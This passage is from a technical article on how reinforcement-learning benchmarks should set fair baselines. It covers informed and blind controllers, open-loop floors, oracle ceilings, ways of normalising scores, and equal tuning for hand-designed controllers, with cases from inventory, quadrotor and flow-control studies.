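The two optimisation methods differ in how much of the information they can use. Informed stochastic programming samples demand paths that spread around the correct average, so its plan includes a sensible reserve for bad luck. Deterministic planning can use a better estimate of the average, but not information about the spread.

Maggiar and colleagues' formula for y* shows how costly this can be. If we use the prices from Haines and Baisa's shop, ignore its fixed charge for orders, and assume immediate delivery, each unit short costs £2.60 (the lost margin of £1.60 plus the £1.00 penalty) and each unit left over costs £0.30. The formula gives 2.60 / 2.90, so the shop should hold enough stock to meet all demand on about 90% of days. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 20, the right level is about 26 units for a standard deviation of 5 and about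 33 for a standard deviation of 10.

A shop that plans for the average stocks 20 units in both cases and runs out on about half of all days. At the smaller spread, shortages and leftovers cost it about £5.80 a day, compared with £2.60 if it stocked the right amount. At the larger spread, both figures double. Even a perfect forecast of the average would not prevent this loss.

The heuristics fit the same pattern. The newsvendor, echelon and (s,S) rules calculate their targets from demand parameters, and they gained between 10 and 14 points when they were given the true values. Exponential smoothing reacts to recent demand in both its informed and blind versions, and it gained almost nothing.

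The value of information also depends on how much the blind version can already infer. When demand is steady, an average over ten periods of history is typically within about 1.4 units of the true average of 20. After a sudden jump, that simple average is misleading and takes ten more periods, a third of an episode, to catch up. The benchmark's results closely match this pattern. In the four scenarios with steady demand, the informed version of stochastic programming earned 97% of the oracle's profit, compared with 92% for the blind version. The gap was larger in the ten scenarios with changing demand and no goodwill (99% versus 61%) and in the eight with goodwill (89% versus 58%).

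Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, offer a way to measure how much remains hidden. Let θ be the hidden condition, s the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Their "predictive headroom" is

I(θ; s′ | s, a),

the amount by which knowledge of θ would improve a prediction of the next state for someone who already has the current state and the action. In one of their tests, an agent moves at random on a grid while a hidden wind pushes it. Averaged evenly over the open squares, with every wind treated as equally likely, the wind was worth 0.871 nats (a unit of information). At the positions that the agent actually reached it was worth only 0.077, mostly because an agent that has drifted towards one wall already carries evidence of the wind in its position. When the experimenters moved the agent to a random position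 every two steps, the figure rose to 0.723.

A benchmark can therefore vary its hidden conditions widely and still leave an informed variant little to gain. Smirnov and colleagues measured only predictions under random actions and trained no policies, so low headroom is only a possible reason for a small gap. In gym-invmgmt, low headroom cannot fully explain why the graph controller gained so little, because the demand parameters lifted the newsvendor rule to 70%, while the informed graph controller reached only 61%.

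### The informed network that did worse

Extra inputs may have harmed SAC, which lost 19.9 points, but the benchmark's design allows another explanation. Irrelevant inputs severely damaged the trained policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but the demand parameters in this benchmark are relevant.

Barati and Hu trained a separate SAC checkpoint for each network and version, and they trace most of the loss to poor training on the five-location chain. Many of their learned checkpoints, like Haines and Baisa's networks, come from a single training run, and the ten evaluation seeds cannot show what a second run would have produced. If SAC fails to train properly on the chain one time in four, whatever its inputs, the chance that the informed run fails and the blind run succeeds is ¼ × ¾, or about 19%. In that case, an experimenter with one run of each would see a large loss that the information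 did not cause.

Barati and Hu describe the result as checkpoint instability and warn against expecting a steady benefit from richer observations. Their caution should also apply to results that look more natural, such as residual RL's gain of 15.2 points. Residual RL is trained too, so a lucky informed run or an unlucky blind one could have inflated its gain. The heuristics and optimisers have no training runs, so their gains can't be inflated in this way.

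In experiments with repeated training, giving a controller information about hidden physical conditions sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. *Contextualize Me* (2022) compares learned controllers that see these conditions with otherwise similar ones that do not. On a simulated walker in fluids of varying thickness, with five training seeds, the informed versions learned faster and reached higher scores. In tests, the version that received only the fluid's thickness performed better than the one that received every physical parameter. On a pendulum of varying length, with 20 seeds, average performance did not differ meaningfully, but the averages were very uncertain because some runs never learned the task. On a cart that balances a pole, the blind version did much better when pole length and gravity both varied. The suggested reason is that the two effects cancel out, so the extra inputs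 would add nothing useful.

Training settings are another possible cause. According to *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding such conditions to the inputs changes how a network learns and may call for very different settings. Valiyev trained the hydrogen controllers with and without forecasts under identical settings and presented this as a condition of fairness, but those settings may suit the smaller set of inputs better. Tuning each version separately, with the same tuning budget, would be a fairer test of what the forecasts are worth.

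To find out why SAC did worse when given the demand parameters, an experimenter could tune the informed and blind versions separately and train each several times. It would also help to train a third version that has as many inputs as the informed one but receives demand parameters from randomly chosen other scenarios. If this version did as badly as the informed one, the larger input would be the likely cause. If only the informed version did badly, the problem would more likely be how the network uses the true parameters.

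### How equal the two columns are

The "informed" methods in gym-invmgmt don't all receive the same information. Stochastic programming receives the average path of future demand, while the heuristics use current demand parameters and in some cases the variance. A path of future averages can show a jump in demand before it happens, which a current average cannot. Some of the 21.7-point gap between informed stochastic programming and informed residual RL may therefore come from better information rather than better planning.

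The two scenarios that replay Walmart sales need checking because their demand is a fixed series, and its "average path" could be the series itself. A planner given that path would have the actual future demand and would belong with the oracle.

The blind versions can also have unequal information. A network without memory that receives only the benchmark's basic observation, which includes a single period of demand, has much less evidence about the demand rate than a planner that uses the whole history.

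Barati and Hu acknowledge the underlying problem. They write that the roles they compare are not mathematically identical, and that readers should not treat the controllers as if they had all solved the same problem. They also list several other limits:

- The scenarios cover common patterns in the research literature and are not a representative sample of supply chains.
- The Walmart data supply only customer demand, so the delivery times, capacities and costs in those scenarios are assumptions.
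- The learned controllers had no repeated training or separate search for settings suited to each architecture, so the results describe particular checkpoints and not how reliably a method trains.
- In the goodwill scenarios, future demand depends on past service, and the oracle's profit is no longer a guaranteed maximum.

In the main results table, the ± figure after each score, such as the 14 in 73 ± 14 for residual RL, is the standard deviation across scenarios. It shows how much performance depends on the scenario and is not a margin of error.

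### Missing versions

Barati and Hu list PPO-Transformer, the best learned controller in the benchmark, only as informed. It combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, with a network that treats each location in the supply chain as a separate item. It reached about 75% of the oracle's profit. Among the informed methods, it trails stochastic programming by about 20 points and leads residual RL by about 2. It also leads blind stochastic programming by about 9 points, but that lead could come entirely from the demand parameters, and the benchmark doesn't show how much profit PPO-Transformer would earn without them.

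Valiyev's study has the opposite gap, because it tests the learned controller with and without forecasts but the optimiser only with them. A blind optimiser would be easy to build. It could, for instance, assume that sunlight, prices and demand will repeat yesterday's pattern, and it might do rather well because all three follow a daily cycle in the simulation. The contract would have to state that this optimiser knows the time of day, which the learned controller without forecasts does not receive.

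Omitting the informed or blind version of a method is most damaging when the better-informed side wins. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rolling-horizon optimisation with learned controllers for heating a simulated building. Only the optimiser receives data on the heat given off inside the building and the temperature of the building's mass. It balanced energy use and comfort better in two cold test episodes, which could be due to either its planning or its extra information. In the mildest episode, SAC, one of the learned controllers, did better than the optimiser, which is hard to attribute to information because SAC had less.

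## Policies that see nothing and policies that see the future

Suppose the ferry timetable in the café example is right on only 80% of days, and a trained network that reads it earns an average of 32 a day. To judge that result, a benchmark needs what the café could earn without reading anything as a floor, and what it could earn if each day's demand were known in advance as a ceiling.

| Policy | Information used | Average profit |
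|---|---|---|
| Random, orders 10 or 30 on the toss of a coin | None | 25 |
| Open-loop, always orders 30 | None | 30 |
| Trained network | Timetable | 32 |
| Best possible use of the timetable | Timetable | 34 |
| Oracle, orders exactly the demand | Future demand | 40 |

The network beats the random policy by 7 but the fixed order by only 2. It falls 8 short of the oracle, but better use of the timetable could recover only 2 of those 8.

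### Why a random policy is too low a floor

Many benchmarks use a random policy as the lowest baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, treats it as a sanity check and calls a result unconvincing if the new method beats only a random policy and a weak neural one. Random actions do badly on most tasks, including those where observations are useless, so beating them by a large margin does not show that a policy uses its observations.

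An open-loop policy is a more demanding floor. Its actions depend only on the time, like those of a lawn sprinkler on a timer. If every episode starts in the same state and chance plays no part, some open-loop policy does as well as any policy can, because an experimenter could run the best policy once, write down its actions and repeat them. In the notation used earlier for the value of information,

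value of observing = V(observations and clock) − V(clock),

and in such a task it is zero. The task may still be hard, since finding the right sequence can take a long search. But it cannot show which method makes better use of sensors, memory or forecasts, because none of these can raise the best achievable score.

### Winning battles by the clock

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) ran this test on one of the most popular benchmarks for teams of learning agents. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 battles, or maps, from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, observes only its surroundings, and must cooperate with the others to defeat an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. Researchers used SMAC to compare methods for acting on partial information, but each map had the same units and starting positions in every episode.

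Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop and closed-loop versions of two leading algorithms, MAPPO (a multi-agent form of PPO) and QMIX. The closed-loop versions received the usual observations and the time step. The open-loop versions received only the time step and a label identifying the agent. On several maps, open-loop MAPPO matched the win rate of closed-loop MAPPO. On two maps with slightly outnumbered teams (8 units against 9, and 27 against 30), it won much less often than the closed-loop version but still had a high win rate. They trained open-loop QMIX only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved, and it did well on one where open-loop MAPPO had learned nothing. At least one of the two algorithms found a good open-loop policy on all but four maps. One of those four requires six units to hold a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

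A second experiment supported the same conclusion. A trained QMIX policy estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The researchers trained another network to reproduce these estimates with every unit feature removed from its input. For most of an episode, its error was only 5–10% of the average estimate, so the time step alone was nearly enough to predict how a battle was going.

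However, both versions of the open-loop agent received the game's list of currently legal actions. Attacking an enemy is legal only when that enemy is in range, so the list reveals something about where the enemies are and belongs in the information contract. The results may therefore overstate what an agent could do with a clock alone.

The redesigned benchmark, SMACv2, draws unit types and starting positions at random for every episode and gives units their true sight and attack ranges. An open-loop version of MAPPO, trained for 10 million steps with three seeds, learned no good policy on any map, even those where MAPPO and QMIX both won often. SMACv2 supplies the same list of legal actions, so that list alone cannot have been enough to win.

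Randomness makes observations useful, but it doesn't force agents to share what they know. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. Teams came close to solving some of these maps when every agent could see every enemy in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it.

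### Walking with about a dozen numbers

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested single robots. They used five standard tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator, in which simulated bodies learn to run, hop, walk or swim. Their open-loop policy moves each joint i along a wave,

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

where qᵢ is the desired joint position, aᵢ the size of the swing, φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints and bᵢ its centre. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while it pushes, and all joints share these two speeds. That leaves about a dozen numbers to set. A search program finds them by trying many combinations and moving towards those with the highest returns.

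Over ten training seeds, the oscillators performed about as well as PPO and better than DDPG, an older deep-learning algorithm. SAC did better than the oscillators on most of the tasks, but not on swimming. On the running task, the oscillators took 2 minutes to train on a CPU, while PPO took 10 and SAC took 80 (30 with a GPU).

The system was open-loop only in how it chose the desired joint positions. A proportional-derivative controller, a standard component in robotics, then computed torques from the difference between the desired and measured positions, so these results don't show that the tasks require no feedback. The wave also builds in the knowledge that walking is rhythmic, which a general-purpose network must learn. Still, the comparison shows that a learned policy can match PPO's score on these tasks without using observations to choose its gait.

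Raffin and colleagues then added noise to a single sensor, which sharply reduced SAC's performance but did not affect the oscillators. When they trained SAC with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the reading and kept most of its performance, which suggests that the ordinary SAC policy depended on an input it did not need. Random pushes, however, did reduce the oscillators' performance. A benchmark with pushes would therefore be a better test of feedback than one without.

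The last test used a cat-sized four-legged robot with springs in its joints. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the real robot, while the oscillators' fell from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in simulation but that the real motors could not follow. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulator's physics during training, so the result does not show that SAC fails on real robots in general. The speeds are averages over ten test episodes, which again measure a particular policy rather than the algorithm.

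### Playing back recorded actions

The December 2025 flow-control experiment described earlier uses open-loop references in a physical system. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, an agent rotates a cylinder in a water channel to raise or lower its drag. One reference is a hand-designed open-loop policy from earlier fluid-dynamics research, which turns the cylinder back and forth in a sine wave. The experimenters also recorded the actions of agents that had flow measurements, then played each recording back five times without any observations. The first three rows of the table are averages over ten training runs.

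| Policy | Drag increase | Drag reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with flow measurements | 25.5% | 32.4% |
| The same actions, played back | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Trained and run without flow measurements | 1.8% | 31.4% |
| Hand-designed sine wave | 26.6% | 29.7% |

Replaying a fixed recording of actions achieved most of the increase in drag that agents had found only with flow measurements. The agents probably needed the measurements to find it because drag usually fell at first, even in episodes where it later rose. Without the measurements, the early reward counts against the actions that later increase drag.

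The experiment also shows why a failed open-loop test is weak evidence that no open-loop policy can succeed. No run without flow measurements learned to increase drag, even though a simple sine wave does so. Similarly, a winning fixed sequence may exist on the four SMAC maps where training found none. The evidence is stronger for SMACv2, where random starting positions give a reason to expect fixed sequences to fail.

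Playing back recorded actions is an easy test for any trained policy, but in a simulator it requires new evaluation seeds. With the original seed, the simulator would repeat the same events, so the recording would reproduce the original score even if the policy had chosen every action in response to an observation. The water channel avoids this problem because its turbulent flow never repeats exactly. However, the experimenters let the water settle before each trial and did not test whether a recording still works after a disturbance.

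In an inventory benchmark, the corresponding floor is the best fixed order or the best fixed schedule of orders. Barati and Hu's main results include no such policy, so readers cannot tell from them how much of each controller's score comes from responding to events.

### What an oracle can and cannot do

Barati and Hu use an oracle to set a ceiling on profit. In scenarios where the shop's actions do not affect demand, the oracle is an optimisation program that receives an episode's whole demand sequence. It calculates the most profitable orders for all 30 periods, under the same lead times, capacities and costs as every other controller.

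No controller can beat this oracle in any episode, and a deployable one can rarely equal it. If f(a, D) is the profit from order a when demand is D, then

E[maxₐ f(a, D)] ≥ maxₐ E[f(a, D)].

The left side is the average profit of the oracle, which picks the best order for each outcome. The right side is the best average profit for a policy that must pick one order before the outcome is known. For a café with no timetable, the two sides are 40 and 30, so the best policy earns 75% of the oracle's profit. The missing 25% is due to the café's uncertainty about the outcome, and training could not recover it.

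### When orders change future demand

In the eight goodwill scenarios, a shortage reduces later demand, so there is no fixed demand sequence to give the oracle. Goodwill multiplies average demand. If it starts at 1, it can fall to 0.2 or rise to about 1.35 within an episode, depending on how often the shop runs out. Barati and Hu start from a pessimistic and an optimistic guess at demand and search for a plan that is consistent with the demand it would produce.

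A consistent plan is not always the best one. Suppose a shop sells units for 3 each on two successive days. On the first day it has 20 customers and can buy 15 units for 1 each, but any more cost 5 each. On the second day every unit costs 1. If the shop serves everyone on the first day, 20 customers come on the second. Otherwise, only 10 come.

A planner that treats demand as given skips the expensive units because each would lose 2. It earns 30 on the first day and 20 on the second, for a total of 50. Starting from a forecast of 20 customers on the second day would lead to the same plan, because the shortage would lower the number to 10. A shop that serves everyone earns 20 on the first day and 40 on the second, for a total of 60, which is 120% of the planner's supposed ceiling of 50.

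Barati and Hu therefore do not call their reference in these scenarios a certified upper bound, and nobody knows how far it is from the true maximum.

### Tasks built around a known answer

Another way to get a reliable ceiling is to choose a policy first and then construct a task for which it is optimal. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*.

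A small example shows how the proof of optimality works. A cart is at distance s from its target, the controller moves it by a, and each step costs s² + 2a². Suppose the designer wants the lowest possible total cost from s to be 2s². For any action, add the cost of this step to the supposed best cost from the next position, then subtract the supposed best cost from here:

s² + 2a² + 2(s + a)² − 2s² = (s + 2a)².

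The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a = −s/2. The best policy is therefore to move half the remaining distance each time, with a cost of 2s². From a distance of 10, the minimum cost is 200. A controller that goes straight to the target has a cost of 300, which is 50% above the optimum regardless of how other controllers score.

This task is easy to solve in the ordinary direction. Ouerdane and colleagues apply the same check to robot arms, vehicles with delayed steering and a simplified quadrotor, which are much harder to solve that way. They hide the answer from the learner and use it only for scoring. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026), an earlier paper in the same line of work, notes that the method can also test classical controllers, which would allow learned and classical controllers to be scored on the same scale.

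The learning algorithms' results vary greatly by task. On a robot arm with varied starting positions, TD3 came closest to the optimum. With a fixed starting position, PPO was closest by a wide margin. PPO was also the only algorithm to come near the optimum on a vehicle with delayed steering.

On another set of tasks, where the best action changes abruptly at a boundary, SAC ranked first. Its average cost was still about twice the known minimum, and PPO's was about six times the minimum, which a ranking alone would not show. Training was deliberately limited to 30,000 steps. One of the five task configurations does not meet the paper's condition for a certified optimum, and it is unclear whether the averages include it.

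Ouerdane and colleagues also deal with learners that cannot observe the full state. If J is expected cost, π the learned policy and J* the lowest cost achievable with the information in brackets, then

J(π) − J*(full state) = [J(π) − J*(own information)] + [J*(own information) − J*(full state)].

The first bracket is the learning gap and the second is the information penalty. Better training could close only the learning gap. If the oracle is the ceiling, the café's shortfall splits the same way: 40 − 32 = (34 − 32) + (40 − 34). The information penalty, which comes from the unreliable timetable, is three quarters of that shortfall.

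The split is exact only if the designer knows the best policy under the learner's own information. Ouerdane and colleagues ensure this by building tasks in which a short summary of past observations contains everything relevant to the next decision. In most realistic tasks with hidden conditions, no one can calculate that policy. A constructed task also gives little evidence about performance in a real warehouse or aircraft, as they acknowledge. It is more useful for finding where an algorithm fails.

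### Testing for room to improve before training

An oracle can also help an engineer decide whether to train a network. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, propose a screening test that needs only recorded data and an approximate model of the system.

The first part compares two rolling-horizon optimisers in simulation. One assumes that there will be no disturbances, and the other knows every disturbance in advance. The "knowledge advantage" is the average of

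1 − (cost with perfect knowledge / cost without it).

If it is low, the ordinary optimiser already works well enough and the recommendation is to keep it. Otherwise, the second part checks whether the model's prediction errors depend on the system's state and the controller's action. Schulte and colleagues estimate how much dependence would appear by chance by repeatedly pairing the errors from one recording with the states and actions from another. Errors that pass this check have a pattern that a network might learn, and "learnability" measures the pattern's strength from 0 to 1.

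They then tuned and trained PPO and SAC anyway, with five training seeds each, to check the test's result. The table gives the costs of the tuned optimiser and of the better of the two learning algorithms.

| Task | Knowledge advantage | Learnability | Optimiser's cost | Best learned cost | Learned runs that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, noise in velocity | 0.11 | Not tested | 101.4 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
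| Pole on a cart, noise in all states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Pole on a cart, friction and uneven track | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.003 | Not tested | 1,332.1 | 1,345.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 0.04 | Not tested | 4.07 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |

In the second row, perfect knowledge would cut the cost by an average of 88%, yet no learned policy improved on the optimiser. The disturbances were purely random, so there was no pattern to learn. A large gap between a controller and an oracle therefore does not by itself show that a better method could close it. In the third row, the disturbance came from the track and followed a pattern that SAC exploited.

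In the first row, the test took just under 9 minutes, while tuning and training SAC took more than 3 hours. Its recommendations were right in all five cases, but only one of them was to use learning. Schulte and colleagues claim only that the test can rule learning out, because a particular algorithm may still fail on a task that passes.

The test could also miss some cases where a learned controller would be useful. It detects errors that depend on the current state and action, so it would miss a pattern over time, such as a busy spell in a shop, unless the pattern affected the estimated state. It also measures only what better information would add to an optimiser, and a learned controller may be worth having for other reasons, such as speed.

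### When a share of the oracle misleads

Reporting profit as a percentage of the oracle's makes scenarios of different sizes look comparable. But the percentage depends on where zero profit lies. If the café in the opening table has to pay rent, every policy's profit falls by the same amount and none of its decisions change:

| Daily rent | Network's profit | Oracle's profit | Share of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
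| 0 | 32 | 40 | 80% |
| 25 | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| 35 | −3 | 5 | −60% |
| 45 | −13 | −5 | 260% |

In the last row, the network loses more than twice as much as the oracle and appears to be far better.

Averaging such percentages can reverse a ranking. Suppose the oracle earns 1,000 in one scenario and 10 in another. Controller X earns 900 and −10, while controller Y earns 800 and 8. X makes more money in total, 890 to 808, but it earns 90% and −100% of the oracle's result, an average of −5%. Y earns 80% in both scenarios.

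Some averages in gym-invmgmt are unstable in this way. Informed SAC averaged −13% of the oracle's profit over the four scenarios with steady demand, with a standard deviation of 53 points. A graph-based controller that first learned by imitating the oracle averaged 3% over the ten scenarios with changing demand and no goodwill, with a standard deviation of 54 points. Heavy losses in a few scenarios, or a small oracle profit in one, could dominate either average, so readers also need the profits themselves.

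Ouerdane and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator of their scores. This prevents division by zero, but the ratio can still become enormous when the best cost is close to zero. A more robust score measures the distance from floor to ceiling:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Rent cancels out of this formula, so with the fixed order as the floor and the oracle as the ceiling, the network scores 2/10, or 20%, in every row of the rent table. The score still depends on the reference policies, so a report should name them. The network would score 47% if the random policy were the floor and the oracle remained the ceiling, and 50% if the fixed order remained the floor and the best use of the timetable were the ceiling. This ratio also becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal, but in that case using information could improve performance only slightly.

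## Giving hand-designed controllers equal tuning and compute

A badly tuned controller can be as weak a baseline as a random policy. If an engineer quickly adjusts the reorder point s and order-up-to level S by hand for a different task, while a network trains on the task and reward used in the test, the comparison partly measures how much effort went into the controller and the network.

### Three inequalities in quadrotor research

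Kunapuli and colleagues examined this problem for quadrotors that have to follow a moving target. The usual hand-designed method is geometric control, which works in two stages. An outer loop calculates the acceleration the aircraft needs:

needed acceleration = −Kₚ(position error) − Kᵥ(velocity error) + target's acceleration + gravity correction.

An inner loop then tilts the aircraft so that its rotors produce this acceleration. The gains Kₚ and Kᵥ set how strongly the controller reacts to each error, and the inner loop has its own gains. The target's acceleration is a feedforward term that lets the aircraft start to turn before it drifts off course, but only if the controller has information about where the target is going.

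Kunapuli and colleagues found three inequalities in earlier comparisons:

- Objective: researchers optimised only the learned controller for a stated reward.
- Task data: some learned controllers practised on the curves used in the test, while engineers usually tune gains with the aircraft hovering, partly because a crash during tuning could destroy it.
- Future reference: some learned controllers received the target's upcoming positions, while many versions of the geometric controller left out the feedforward terms that need them.

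The survey includes four reinforcement-learning papers that compared a learned controller with a geometric one. None of them tuned the geometric controller on the reward, but only one has all three inequalities. In the other three, the learned controller was also trained on hovering and lacked the future positions, so both controllers had those two handicaps.

### Tuning eight gains on the learner's reward

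To remove the inequalities, Kunapuli and colleagues optimised the geometric controller's gains using the same reward and the same family of looping curves as the learner. They cut the 12 gains to eight by using the same values for the two horizontal axes, then tuned them with Optuna, a program that tries out settings and uses the scores so far to pick the next ones. Both controllers received the target's next ten waypoints. The network takes these as raw inputs, while the geometric controller estimates the target's velocity and acceleration from the differences between them.

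The learned controller was trained with PPO and had about 276,000 parameters. Training ran for 200 million simulated steps and took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The tests used an ordinary quadrotor and an "aerial manipulator", a quadrotor with a rigid arm whose tip has to follow the target. The highest possible reward was 15.

Kunapuli and colleagues then took the corrections away one at a time. These are the average rewards for the aerial manipulator on the looping curves:

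| Version | Geometric control | Learned control |
|---|---|---|
| All three corrections | 13.792 | 13.621 |
| Gains set by hand | 13.494 | Not feasible |
| Optimised on hovering instead | 13.695 | 13.494 |
| No future waypoints | 11.937 | 11.559 |
| Integral term instead of waypoints | 11.524 | Not tested |

Tuning changes which controller wins. The hand-tuned geometric controller loses to the fully equipped network by 0.127, while the automatically tuned one beats it by 0.171. But the waypoints matter far more, since tuning is worth about 0.3 to the geometric controller and the waypoints about 1.9. Unequal information is therefore the most damaging of the three inequalities on this task, and an information contract would have revealed it.

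The result is different for hovering, because the target stays still and knowing its future positions doesn't help. The hand-tuned geometric controller scored 12.953, the tuned one 13.720 and the network 13.918. Tuning removed about four fifths of the network's lead.

An automatic search doesn't guarantee good tuning, however. Several earlier papers replaced the feedforward terms with an integral term, which adds up past errors to correct those that persist. The geometric controller did worse with the integral term than with neither, and its hovering score fell to 9.955. Setting the integral gain to zero would have recovered the better controller, so unless the allowed range excluded zero, Optuna stopped well short of the best setting.

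### Results over 1,000 trials

The main comparison gave each controller 1,000 trials on the looping curves.

| Aircraft | Learned: reward | Geometric: reward | Learned: position error | Geometric: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 14.196 | 13.447 | 0.119 m | 0.158 m |
| Aerial manipulator | 13.621 | 13.792 | 0.118 m | 0.136 m |

Kunapuli and colleagues conclude from these results that geometric control outperforms reinforcement learning on reward, but this is true only of the aerial manipulator. On the ordinary quadrotor, the geometric controller falls short of the maximum reward by almost twice as much as the learned one (1.55 against 0.80). In the proceedings abstract, they rate geometric control as equal or better "in most practical settings", but on the project's website they write that there is "no clear winner", which fits the table better.

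They do not report how many times they trained each network or how many settings Optuna tried. The ± figures in their tables are standard deviations over the 1,000 trials, so they measure how much one controller's reward varies from flight to flight. With that many flights, the uncertainty in each average is about 0.05 or less, so the two controllers on the aerial manipulator probably do differ. But a second training run could easily shift the learned score by more than the 0.171 that separates them. A lucky training run is less likely to explain the 0.749 gap on the quadrotor, but could still account for it.

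### Where each quadrotor controller wins

The average reward does not show how each controller's error changes over time. The network corrects a large initial error quickly but keeps a small permanent offset, while the geometric controller takes longer but settles exactly on the target. Kunapuli and colleagues tested the value of speed by having the aerial manipulator catch a thrown ball. The table gives the share of balls caught.

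| Time available | Learned, sees the arm's tip | Learned, sees the centre of mass | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

Like the geometric controller, the network in the middle column works from the aircraft's centre of mass and doesn't observe the tip of the arm. It still caught far more balls when time was short, so this restriction probably doesn't fully explain the geometric controller's failures. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect the geometric controller's two-loop structure. Or its gains may have been wrong for catching, since the team had optimised both controllers for hovering. By their own rule about task data, a fairer test would tune the gains on catching, which might favour a faster and less precise approach.

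The network performed poorly when its training simulator was inaccurate. The basic simulator ignored the response delay and limits of real motors. A network trained in it scored only 2.941 in a more realistic simulator, probably because it had learned to switch the motors abruptly between extremes. The geometric controller scored 12.709 after the same change. When both were optimised in the realistic simulator, the network scored 13.053 and the geometric controller scored 12.595.

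The learned controller also performed better when the quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust varied by up to 20%, scoring 13.558 to the geometric controller's 12.162 when both had been optimized for that range. These published scores contradict the claim on the project's website that geometric control is more robust to such variation.

### Three baselines and three verdicts

*ARGOS* (Mateos-Bravo, Laso and colleagues, 2026) compared learned controllers with both tuned and untuned alternatives. ARGOS manages data analyses on a small cluster of computers. A customer who requests a map of city traffic gives acceptable ranges for the area covered, the share of the data used and the time between updates. Every second, the controller can adjust one of these settings or leave all three unchanged. The reward rises with map quality and falls with the strain on the computers.

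The experiment included three controllers that do not learn. The "static midpoint" keeps every setting in the middle of its range. The "threshold" rule lowers quality when the machines are under pressure and raises it again afterwards, using untuned thresholds. The "best-fixed" reference also keeps its settings constant, but Mateos-Bravo and colleagues chose them for each of five workload types from nine candidates, using separate tuning seeds. The table gives the average reward per decision for one of the two ways of running the software; the other gave similar results.

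| Rival | Its reward | PPO's lead (PPO scored 0.390) | Evaluation seeds PPO won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static midpoint | 0.229 | +0.161 | 5 of 5 |
| Threshold rule | 0.456 | −0.066 | 1 of 5 |
| Best fixed setting | 0.544 | −0.154 | 0 of 5 |

DQN scored 0.376 and had the same pattern of wins and losses. A paper that included only the midpoint could have reported that deep reinforcement learning consistently beat the fixed controller, even though it consistently lost to a fixed setting chosen from nine.

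Mateos-Bravo and colleagues stress that DQN and PPO recovered 67–72% of the best fixed setting's reward. But the midpoint already recovers 42% on the same scale, so PPO covers only about half the distance from the midpoint to the best fixed setting.

The learned policies were trained separately for each type of workload, so choosing the best fixed setting for a known workload did not give it an unfair advantage. That setting had the highest reward in all five workloads, even though the load changed during the tests and, as Mateos-Bravo and colleagues point out, a fixed setting cannot react when pressure changes during a request. It is an open-loop policy, so the learned controllers gained no advantage over it from their observations.

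Another inequality may have hurt the learned controllers. Mateos-Bravo and colleagues changed the rule for assigning work to machines after training the networks and did not retrain them. They chose the fixed settings under the new rule, which they also used in the tests. Retraining the networks might recover some of the 0.154.

The averages also obscure the fact that learning helped in the heaviest workload. There, the threshold rule kept cutting quality and its reward dropped almost to zero, at 0.006 and 0.035 in the two versions of the software, while DQN and PPO earned between 0.255 and 0.330. Later trials with many customers at once compared the learned controllers only with the midpoint. They support replacing that default with the networks, but don't show whether a tuned setting would have done better.

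### Heuristics written by coding agents

Tuning adjusts the numbers in a controller whose structure is already fixed. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) also automated the design of the structure, using coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise programs. The agent inspects the observations, actions and reward, writes a short control program, runs it in the simulator and revises it based on the result. Finally, it removes parts that do not help and tests the final program, for example on new seeds.

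The comparison covered 13 simulated problems, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder and calming waves in a falling film of liquid. The best heuristic beat the best of PPO, SAC and TD3 on eight problems, matched it on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, the heuristic cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best learned policy.

The search budgets were equal in one respect. Each coding agent had the same number of simulator steps as the corresponding learning algorithm, and Garnier and colleagues charged it for runs that it abandoned early. They write that the comparison therefore isolates the way the controller is represented and searched for. Several other differences remain:

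- Compute: the step budget leaves out the agent's own reasoning. On the falling-film problem, the main agent, Codex, processed about 21 million tokens (most of them repeated text read from a cache) at a cost of $13.95. Its average cost was $11.90 per problem.
- Prior knowledge: a language model has probably absorbed a great deal of control engineering from its training text, while the networks start from random weights.
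- Tuning: Garnier and colleagues reproduced the learned baselines from the benchmarks' official code. If the settings in that code were poor for some problems, part of the heuristics' lead comes from tuning.
- Number of attempts: four different agents worked on seven of the problems, each with a full budget, and the main count uses the best heuristic for each problem. The learned side had three algorithms to choose from.

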